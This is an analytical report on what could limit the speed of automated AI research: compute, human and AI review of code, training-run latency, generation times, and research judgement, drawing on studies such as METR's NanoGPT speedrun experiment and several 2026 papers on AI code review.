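| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |

From the first row to the second, better algorithms help as much as usual. In the third row, the algorithms need more training compute than the laboratory has, so capability cannot rise above T², which is 4. An automated laboratory with a fixed T could keep discovering better algorithms, but the AI systems it trained with them would be no better at research, so the feedback loop would stop. In the last row, quadrupling the training compute multiplies capability by 16, because the laboratory can now use the algorithms it had already found.

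Real algorithms presumably fall somewhere between the two formulas. Cunningham and colleagues used algorithmic progress of 3 times a year in their calibration, but they summarise the evidence of Gundlach and colleagues as 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and 1.5 times at small scale. By the same arithmetic, the productivity gain needed per index point would rise from 15% to 18% at the frontier rate and to 42% at the small-scale rate.

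As noted earlier, a laboratory with fixed chips might look for different algorithms. It would have little reason to seek algorithms too big to run on its chips, and couldn't check that they worked. Some academic laboratories already develop methods that make the most of small runs.

### Where the chips go

A laboratory could also escape a shortage of training compute for a while by taking chips from elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments. To get this figure, it subtracted the estimated cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's released models from the company's spending as reported in the press. The remainder includes generating synthetic data, basic research and training models that OpenAI never released, so the share for experiments in the narrow sense is smaller.

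*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
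| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends on a rough guess about one family of video models, and falls to about 12% without it. The figures also measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because of waiting, failed jobs and debugging, so experiments' share of the actual computation is lower than their share of spending.

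If final training runs take a tenth of a laboratory's compute, a laboratory with algorithms it can't yet use could make one run up to ten times larger by moving all its other compute to that run. It could do this only once, and its experiments would stop during the run.

Spending data can also help estimate the weight of compute in the production formula, since an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity when spending is efficient. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers, which leaves $2.9 billion for everything else. Even if all of that paid for researchers, compute would make up 59% of the research budget, compared with the 50% Forethought assumes. With ρ at −0.2, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.59 lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 14. However, the figures are projections from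 late 2025 and may leave out stock given to staff, which would raise labour's share of the budget.

The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, it reached 10%, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual level.

The same chips can run experiments or AI workers. In early 2026 OpenAI moved some of its chips from experiments to AI workers, so it must have thought the next chip was worth more there. It behaved as if labour were scarcer than experiments, and it would not have moved the chips if experiments had been so scarce that extra labour was useless. The shift is also weak evidence against a strongly negative ρ, which would mean that labour and experiments have to be combined in nearly fixed proportions. Better models get more work out of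 each chip, so with fixed proportions OpenAI could have met its need for labour with fewer chips and used the rest for experiments.

Neither inference is secure. Coding agents had only recently become good enough for wide use, and a company adopting any new tool shifts spending towards it. The agents may also have taken over coding that people used to do, leaving total labour much the same. And a company that divides its chips well stops moving them once an extra chip would be equally useful for experiments and for AI workers, so the shift doesn't mean experiments became plentiful. A clearer sign of a compute bottleneck would be the share for AI workers falling while the models kept improving.

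### Agents and people on the same problem

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set score as fast as possible on a fixed set of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Most of the early gains came from techniques that others had already developed, but since January 2025 most of the ideas have been original, and contestants have still cut the time by 57%. This is some support for the view that researchers find different improvements when they can't add compute. Muon, a training method that came out of the contest, has since spread widely.

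METR (2026) used this contest for the experiment in which AI agents' gains levelled off while people kept making progress. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total and improved speed by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code, then corrected for the model's tendency to estimate too low. It settled on 16 hours for each 1%, which at $150 an hour gives roughly the $2,500 cited earlier. The estimate leaves out background thinking and discussing ideas, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year.

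METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for inference and experiments, starting from the March 2026 record. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR retested it. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought a 4% speedup.

METR summarises each model by its expenditure horizon, the budget below which the agent achieves more improvement than people do for the same money. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest, but they depend heavily on a guess about how much people need to spend for each 1% improvement. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if that figure were $1,000, and $14,400 if it were $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, and called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

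People and agents also used very different mixes of labour and compute. The agents had 32 chips available throughout, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The two contributors set 25 records between them, and each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute in total. If each record took 24 hours of work, the average for the six that METR asked about, their labour was worth about $90,000 and compute was less than a tenth of the total cost. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR thinks a better setup would have made the agents' experiments much cheaper without improving their best results much.

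On this task, a lack of good ideas limited the agents before a lack of chips did. But a two-minute training run takes little compute to repeat, whereas METR notes that testing an algorithm for a frontier model can take millions of dollars of compute. The agents in the study also worked without a person to steer them. METR did not test the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

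METR explains the pattern with an "apple-picking model". Agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach any others, so once those are gone, more agents find little. People are slower but can reach higher. This is why a laboratory whose agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000 can't double the gain by running the agent twice. Earlier agents also leave less for later ones. In April, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents, and at least one of them came before METR's starting point, so some of the low apples had probably gone by then.

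The model matters for the argument about ρ because it produces a plateau that looks just like a compute ceiling, where adding AI workers stops helping. The laboratory needs more chips if compute is the cause, but a better AI model if the cause is the agents' reach. Anyone who fitted the production formula to the agents' results alone would find a strongly negative ρ and attribute the plateau to compute, even if the agents' reach had caused it.

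### A trial with random budgets

Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that could separate the effects of research labour and experiment compute. A laboratory would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, then compare their progress. Random budgets avoid the main problem with the price data, which is that growing companies increase their staff, compute and model size all at once. The trial would be expensive because researchers and chips are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of extra people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

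However, doubling labour is too small a change to settle the dispute. The table shows how much research speeds up under the production formula when labour rises and compute stays fixed, with equal weights on labour and compute.

| Increase in labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

No trial with a realistic number of teams could distinguish 1.41 from 1.38. The managers' answers would help show which input is scarcer today, but not what happens when labour becomes a hundred times more abundant. Only AI labour makes a hundredfold increase affordable, but a trial using it would face the apple-picking problem, so it would need to test both better models and more copies of the same model.

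Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned to run randomised trials. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the data they wanted from laboratories and cited no results from one. A laboratory may have run its own and kept the results private. METR came closest with an informal comparison in its NanoGPT work, where agents in earlier versions had eight chips and later ones had 32 and could run experiments in parallel. The later agents spent their inference budget about twice as fast and seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments, but METR calls these observations anecdotal and does not report whether the extra chips led to a faster model.

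## Whether review can keep pace with production

The forecasts also differ on review. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to run short of human attention early, while the models from the AI Futures Project and Forethought have no separate term for people checking AI-produced work. Those models calculate how much research gets done, but a shortage of reviewers first makes finished work wait longer, which the production formula cannot represent.

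### How a review queue grows

Take the ten reviewers from the earlier example, who can check 30 experiments a week between them. Experiments arrive at irregular times and some take longer to check than others, so a queue forms even when the reviewers have time to spare. In the simplest model of a queue, which treats the reviewers as one team checking one item at a time, the average number of weeks from submission to verdict is

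time = 1 / (30 − arrivals per week)

| Arrivals per week | Average time to a verdict | Experiments waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 weeks (half a working day) | 2 |
| 25 | 0.2 weeks (one working day) | 5 |
| 28 | 0.5 weeks | 14 |
| 29 | 1 week | 29 |
| 30 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When arrivals rise from 20 to 29 experiments a week, production grows by 45% but the wait for review becomes ten times as long. A laboratory could therefore double its output of code several times without noticing any problem with review, then face a serious one after a small further increase. At 40 arrivals a week, the backlog grows by ten a week, and after three months about 130 experiments are waiting, more than four weeks of review.

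The bottleneck can also appear when arrivals stay the same but each item gets harder to check. If every check takes 20% longer, the reviewers' capacity falls from 30 items a week to 25. At 24 arrivals a week, the average time to a verdict then rises from a sixth of a week to a full week.

In the production formula, extra labour always raises output at least a little, but in this queue, submissions beyond 30 a week add nothing to output and delay everything behind them, including the most valuable experiments.

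In practice, backlogs rarely grow forever, because people react to them. Authors submit less, reviewers skim, or managers let some changes through unread. A shortage of review may therefore lead to less thorough checking while waiting times look normal.

### What one company did with three times the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.

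The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. The number of contributors also grew, so the total rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
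| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Based on these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that got a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, not much more than the number of reviewers. Careful human review apparently grew only about as fast as the company added reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled.

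Among pull requests that got a written human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Delays fell more across all pull requests, because most no longer went through written human review.

The company's measures of quality hardly moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging AI-written code, but the number of new features they opened rose by nearly as much, which suggests they were simply busier.

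He and colleagues infer that human attention and judgement become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. They take the quality figures only as evidence against a sudden drop, since those figures miss outages, hard-to-maintain code and undiscovered bugs. They treat the company's gains as an upper bound because it had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools. Developers also chose when to start using AI. With strict controls for company-wide changes, the gain associated with AI use falls from 2.09 times to about 1.5 times.

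### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for the same effect across more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work unattended.

| Measure of output | Multiple after adoption |
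|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to the human stages of the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows, which corresponds to a substitution parameter of −3, far below Epoch AI's −0.4. If both inputs had equal weight, unlimited AI output at one stage could raise the output of the next by only about 26%. Releases can rise by more than that because AI also helps with the later stages.

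Review explains at most part of the pattern. The steepest fall, from 17.3 to 2.8, comes before anyone reviews a pull request, and some of it probably reflects AI tools writing longer code. The drop from 2.5 to 1.3 includes the effects of review, but also of decisions about what is worth launching. Teams can also put more changes into each release, which a count of releases would not show. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose but their total use did not, which suggests a limit that comes well after review, such as users' attention.

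Neither study covers an AI laboratory's experiments, which researchers can often run before anyone has reviewed the code.

### What automated reviewers catch

The most obvious way to raise review capacity is to have AI do the reviewing, as the company in the first study did. Anthropic tested this on its own past bugs and estimated that if Claude had read every change to the codebase, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. This is a real gain, since the company's engineers had missed those bugs, but about two-thirds would still have got through. Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, which would take up reviewers' time.

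Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a larger test from bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97, so reviewing the 2,000 weekly experiments in the earlier example would cost about $6,000 a week.

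Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the other half. Together they would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs. But agents did up to 25.5% worse on private code from a large company, where fewer bugs were visible in the change itself and more of them required knowledge of the wider project. This might also be why Anthropic's figure is lower.

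Two further studies make AI review look much worse, because they tested verdicts rather than lists of comments. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), ten AI models judged whether finished code was correct and were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

Suppose 20 of every 100 submitted changes are wrong. A lenient reviewer that accepts 85% of wrong code lets 17 of them through. A strict reviewer that rejects half of the correct code sends back 40 good changes and, by the study's figures, stops at most 13 of the 20 bad ones.

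The gap between 72% and 53% has at least two causes. The first test does not penalize a reviewer for wrong comments, even if four out of five are wrong. The faulty code in the second test came from agents that had already tested their work and declared it finished, so it no longer contained the easy mistakes.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. Even at its best setting, each model accepted at least 45% of the faulty changes, which had passed a benchmark's tests but failed stricter ones. Raising Opus 5.5's effort from low to high cut its acceptance of these changes from 67% to 45%. The sample is small, and two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a review tool.

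### Tests and sampling

A good test lets a computer check every submission with almost no human effort. A test's value depends on how thorough it is and who writes it. Shen and colleagues found that stricter tests rejected 18.6% of more than 14,000 AI-written changes that had passed the standard tests of a well-known coding benchmark. Agents' own tests are an even weaker check. Cuadron and Gupta found that these tests barely reduced the chance of an unnoticed mistake.

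Even crude outside feedback helps more. In the same study, agents worked through chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code from the last, and completed 51% of the chains on average. They completed 59% when they were told only that verification had failed after each failed request and had one chance to fix the code. For two of the models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of feedback without that detail. A somewhat unreliable checker was still useful, since wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most two percentage points.

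In each of these cases, someone had already written tests for correctness. Much research produces results with no agreed test of correctness, so this method can't reduce reviewers' work there.

If people can review only 30 of the 2,000 experiments run each week, a random sample gives a rough estimate of how often the work is wrong. Three errors in 30 checks would be consistent with a true error rate from about 2% to 27%. Random sampling would catch few of the individual errors, because nearly all the faulty experiments would go unchecked.

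Choosing the sample by risk should work better. Yang and colleagues found that agents miss more bugs in large changes, and many more when finding the bug requires looking beyond the change itself. They therefore advise putting more review effort, human and automated, into complex changes, but they did not test this advice. The software company came closer to a trial, since by April 2026 almost a third of its pull requests had no human review, but it did not choose those at random.

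Sampling is also riskier when work builds on earlier work. In the chains of 20 requests, an agent that started from code with an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code, and the mistakes were seldom fixed later. An unnoticed error in an experiment could do similar damage if it determined which experiments came next.

### Why a second reviewer can add little

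A second reviewer helps when the two miss different faults. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the share rises to 19.5%. If they miss exactly the same faults, it is 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family are likely to share blind spots because they share a design, training data and training rewards. Without a separate specification, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Review is weaker still when a model checks its own work, because most of the remaining faults are ones it has already missed.

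There is suggestive evidence that a reviewer misses more errors when it shares the author's blind spots. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), one AI model wrote solutions to programming problems, and either the same model or another revised them without running the code. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of the problems alone, 84.5% when it reviewed its own drafts and 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them. Shared blind spots could explain the difference between the two reviewers, but Claude was also the better programmer and solved 91.4% alone. Reviewing its own drafts did not improve Claude's score, and review by GPT-5.5 lowered it to 82.8%. So a different reviewer is not always better, and skill may matter as much as independence.

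In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. When an AI reviewer raised a point that no human had, the point was correct 81.8% of the time. One AI reviewer therefore adds something to a human panel, but three AI reviewers are worth much less than three separate opinions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI conference in which 53.9% of the people surveyed found the AI reviews useful, and 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught.

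### A passing shortage or a lasting limit

On one reading, the progress that created the shortage of review will also end it. Automated reviewers improved by about 24 percentage points in five months and cost a few dollars per review, and the software company merged three times as many changes without a measured drop in quality. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents replace human inspection, and suggests requiring several different models to agree as a way to deal with shared blind spots. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects AI to end up both writing and reviewing academic papers, because one author can already produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle.

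For review to keep pace with production, the share of work that needs a person has to fall as fast as production rises. If code output rises eightfold, as Anthropic reported per engineer, the same number of reviewers working at the same speed can keep up only by reading an eighth of the share they read before. At the software company, production tripled while the share of work that got any human review fell by only about a quarter, and reviewers coped by commenting less.

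On the other reading, review remains a limit wherever a person has to vouch for the result. An AI reviewer can replace people only if they know how often it is wrong, which they can measure only on cases where the right answer is known. Such cases are hard to find. Shen and colleagues had to correct the labels on 11 of their 90 changes. For 32 of the 55 changes they finally counted as wrong, the failed test may have checked for something nobody asked for. *The End of Code Review* concedes that an AI reviewer may also silently approve work where an unsure human would speak up.

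The first reading looks stronger for ordinary code, where tests exist and a team can undo a bad change in minutes. The second looks stronger for a training method that will shape the next model, or for evidence that a model is safe to release, because a mistake there has serious consequences and may go unnoticed.

Whether review limits the pace of research also depends on when people check the work. If work has to wait for approval, extra submissions queue up and review can set the pace. If people check afterwards, work continues at machine speed but may build on errors. In Anthropic's scenario of AI systems that build their successors, people move into oversight, validation and verification but no longer limit the pace, which is possible only if the AI systems don't have to wait for them to finish.

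## Whether waiting for runs limits the speed of research

AI systems that don't wait for human approval still have to wait for their runs to finish. AI 2027 lists both latency and hardware as causes of sharply diminishing returns, while Forethought's basic growth model leaves out the time needed to train each new AI system.

### A chain of dependent runs

Suppose a laboratory wants to improve a training method through a series of ten tests, where the result of each test determines what to try next. Each test requires a five-day run, so the series takes 50 days. With ten times as many chips, the laboratory can work on ten series at once, but each still takes 50 days.

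Extra chips can save time if the laboratory runs possible follow-up tests before it knows which one it will need. If each test can only succeed or fail, the laboratory can run the current test alongside both of the tests that might follow. These three runs complete two steps of the chain in five days. To complete more steps at once, the laboratory has to run the tests that would follow every combination of results.

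| Runs at once | Links settled every five days | Time for ten links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 days |
| 3 | 2 | 25 days |
| 31 | 5 | 10 days |
| 1,023 | 10 | 5 days |

With 31 runs at once, the laboratory discards 26 of them. If each test had three possible results, settling all ten links at once would take 29,524 runs. AI coders could easily write that many experiments, so the extra speed mostly requires more compute. Latency therefore limits a laboratory that is short of chips sooner than one with chips to spare.

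A laboratory can also speed up a single run by using more chips. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so extra chips help only by splitting the work within each step. As the work is split more finely, the chips spend more of their time exchanging results, which limits the speedup, by Amdahl's law.

### Training the next model

The longest wait is usually for the training of a new model, which must happen before most discoveries about training methods can improve the AI systems that do a laboratory's research. Eth and Davidson count this wait as one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, because pretraining can occupy large data centres for several months.

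Few measurements of the wait have been published. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put a leading model's training run at about three months and the gap between frontier releases at one to two years. Releases have since become more frequent. Claude Opus 5 was released about five months after Claude Opus 4.6, with other versions in between, although a new version number doesn't show that a company trained a model from scratch. Epoch AI found that training runs for notable models had been getting longer by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, or about sixfold in a decade.

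Eth and Davidson suggest that a laboratory could improve its AI systems without long runs, through better prompts, brief fine-tuning of an existing model, or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. They cite an analysis in which a single technique of this kind often improved performance on a particular task as much as five times the training compute would. These gains come quickly, but Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that an agent repeatedly redesigning its own scaffolding would soon run out of improvements if the model inside stayed the same.

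Eth and Davidson also imagine AI researchers abandoning machine learning and designing systems directly, with no training. That would remove the wait for runs, but it is speculative, and nobody has made such a method work at the frontier.

Their most concrete proposal is to use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten runs. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a laboratory can cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train with ten times as much effective compute as before. The resulting model would be less capable than one from a full-length run, which would have 30 times as much. The time saved also depends on the kind of gain. A method that needs a third as many updates finishes in a third of the time, but one that reduces the computation in each update may save much less if the chips already spend most of each update exchanging results.

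Laboratories choose how long to train, and they would probably choose shorter runs if progress sped up. Epoch AI calculated the longest run worth doing for a laboratory with a deadline. A longer run includes more days of training but has to start earlier, with fewer or worse chips. If the compute a laboratory can use grows at a continuous rate g, the best length is 1/g, which came to about nine months at the growth rate Epoch AI assumed. The same rule gives 11 months if software efficiency triples every year, and 33 days if software improves ten times as fast.

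The rule is only a rough guide to what laboratories will do. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that past runs exceeded only the shortest of Epoch AI's upper limits, but that the data did not support Epoch AI's account of how researchers choose a run's length.

Forethought estimated how much retraining would slow an explosion. Its median guess is that, ignoring retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the laboratory must also halve the length of its training runs, which it can do with one more software doubling, for a total of about six. Forethought warns that the delay could be much greater if a laboratory can't divide training among enough chips.

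This calculation assumes that laboratories shorten their runs gradually, well before AI has fully automated research. Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which software improves about ten times as fast as today but the first training run is still long. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
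|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already shortened to a month or less, or AI systems improve a lot without retraining. Some of the delay in the table may come from having less compute for research rather than from waiting, because retraining uses half of the compute, all of which would otherwise go to research.

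### Generation time

Software still reaches infinity in every version of that simulation, because the laboratory retrains continuously and each small improvement feeds straight back into research. Ord works out what happens when improvements arrive only with each new AI system. He calls the time taken by one pass through the feedback loop the generation time.

Let A be a measure of an AI system's ability. Economists often write its growth as

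dA/dt = kA^p

If p is 1, ability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord calls this singular growth, and its graph approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. With k = 1, p = 2, a starting value of 2 and time in years, A reaches infinity after half a year.

Now suppose that A improves only once a year, when a new AI system replaces the old one, and that each generation adds A² to A. Over four years A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows faster than any exponential because the yearly multiple keeps rising, from 3 to 7 to 43 to 1,807. But A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations fit before it. Ord shows that A stays finite however much each generation adds, as long as the generation time stays above some minimum.

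Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without an asymptote. This is rare in continuous equations. One example is dA/dt = A log A, whose solution is an exponential of an exponential, but dA/dt = A^p produces an asymptote for any p even slightly above 1. When generations have a fixed length, growth that is faster than exponential never has an asymptote.

To reach an asymptote, a laboratory would have to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time. The time taken by n generations, T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ, would therefore have to approach a limit as n grows. In the table, the generation time always starts at 12 months.

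| How generation time changes | Months for 10 generations | Months for 1,000 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 12 months | 120 | 12,000 | None |
| 12 divided by the generation's number | 35 | 90 | None |
| Falls by 10% each time | 78 | 120 | 120 months |
| Halves each time | 24 | 24 | 24 months |
| Halves until it reaches 1 month | 29 | 1,019 | None |

If the total time spent waiting for runs, summed over all generations, is finite, then adding 1 to ability in each generation would be enough for ability to grow without bound in a finite time. If that total is infinite, no gain per generation can produce this result.

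The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 how generation times could keep halving. If AI systems did the work of making chips faster, each doubling of chip speed would make them think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero in reality. Eth and Davidson suggest that the length of training runs could eventually approach zero if each run is somewhat faster than the last, but they allow that sustaining progress might rule out ever-shorter runs.

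Ord expects growth to accelerate while the generation time is falling, then become a fast exponential once the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally flatten as ability nears its own limit. On this view, latency would eventually stop growth from accelerating, but progress would continue. He notes that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's progress every year.

If each generation takes a minimum time to train, the speed of progress depends on how much ability rises per generation. Davidson's threshold for a software intelligence explosion is a 100,000-fold gain within a year. With three-month generations, each would have to improve software about 18-fold, compared with about 1.3-fold in three months at the recent rate of threefold a year. With one-month generations, each would have to improve it only 2.6-fold. An explosion on this scale would therefore be very hard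 to achieve with a three-month minimum, but conceivable if the minimum were one month.

Shrinking doubling times don't show which case applies. In the example of yearly generations, the doubling time falls from about 7.6 months to 1.1 months in four years, even though the generation time stays the same. Ord therefore proposes requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he does not rule one out.

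### Cycle length and the strength of feedback

Cunningham and colleagues asked a separate question, whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold of 1 for

R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. The length of the cycle doesn't affect whether it grows or fades, and in the basic model neither does the amount of compute or staff.

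Cycle length limits how fast the effect of an improvement can grow. However much research a laboratory does, the effect multiplies by at most R in each cycle, so its growth rate can't exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the time an improvement takes to return as better research. If R is 2, the effect can grow at most fourfold a year with six-month cycles and 16-fold with three-month cycles. Extra chips can't raise this limit unless they shorten the cycle. Slow review and slow runs both lengthen τ, because it covers the whole route from one improvement to the next.

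Burtsev assumed, rather than measured, cycle lengths of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 year in different scenarios. The simulations suggest that a short cycle matters less than strong feedback. Laboratories that shared little and had 0.3-year cycles took 6.1 years to get from an assumed threshold for human-level AI to one for superintelligence. Laboratories that shared their discoveries took 2.8 years, despite having 0.5-year cycles and less research effort.

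With very strong feedback inside a single research system, the same step took 0.45 years, which is less than one half-year cycle. All of that feedback came from AI systems that had not yet reached the human-level threshold. The transition can therefore be fast even with a long cycle if a laboratory already has large gains on the way. The thresholds and feedback strengths are illustrative, so the scenarios show what could happen, not how likely it is.

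### What it costs to save time

Most ways of shortening a cycle use up something else that may be scarce.

| Way of saving time | What it uses up | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on smaller models | Judgement about which results carry over | The algorithm pays off mainly in large runs |
| Stopping runs early | Inference compute for AI systems that watch the runs, and judgement | The benefit appears late in training |
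| Running possible next tests in advance | Experiment compute | The result is one that nobody planned for |
| Using more efficient algorithms for shorter runs | Capability that a longer run would have added | The algorithm doesn't reduce the number of updates |
| Improving AI systems without retraining | Little compute | The improvements run out |

Smaller models save compute as well as time, as does stopping early, so a laboratory that is short of both should try these first.

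Better judgement also shortens the chain of tests. If a researcher with better taste needs four tests instead of ten to find the same improvement, the chain takes 20 days instead of 50. A laboratory without that researcher would need seven runs at once to match that by guessing ahead. Latency is therefore hard to place as a separate stage after review, because how much it limits research depends on how many chips a laboratory can spare and how well it chooses its experiments.

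## Whether judgement and ground truth run short

The pace of research depends partly on whether AI systems can acquire better judgement, which would shorten the chain of experiments a laboratory has to wait for. The candidate order puts "ideas or ground truth" last as a single input, but a laboratory can have plenty of one and very little of the other. In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR's agents ran out of good ideas even though a clock and a fixed target show whether a change has worked. By contrast, a team trying to find out whether an AI system would deceive its developers can think of many experiments, but none that settles the question.

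Judgement is the fourth point on which the forecasts disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI systems to become far better than any person at choosing experiments. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose which problems to work on.

### How a missing score holds back taste

Code suits reinforcement learning because a set of tests can score each attempt in seconds. Scoring a choice of experiment is slower, because a laboratory has to run the experiment, and preferably the alternatives, and then somebody has to judge whether the result was worth having.

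Experts often disagree about which research is good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites trials at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model that learned research taste from such decisions would also learn a lot of noise, so a shortage of ground truth can cause a shortage of good ideas.

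Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher is a scientific problem. In that case, somebody may have to invent a new training method, perhaps because of the missing score or because current methods need too many examples, which matters more in research than in coding. They guess that humans alone would need about five years, with a range of 2 to 15.

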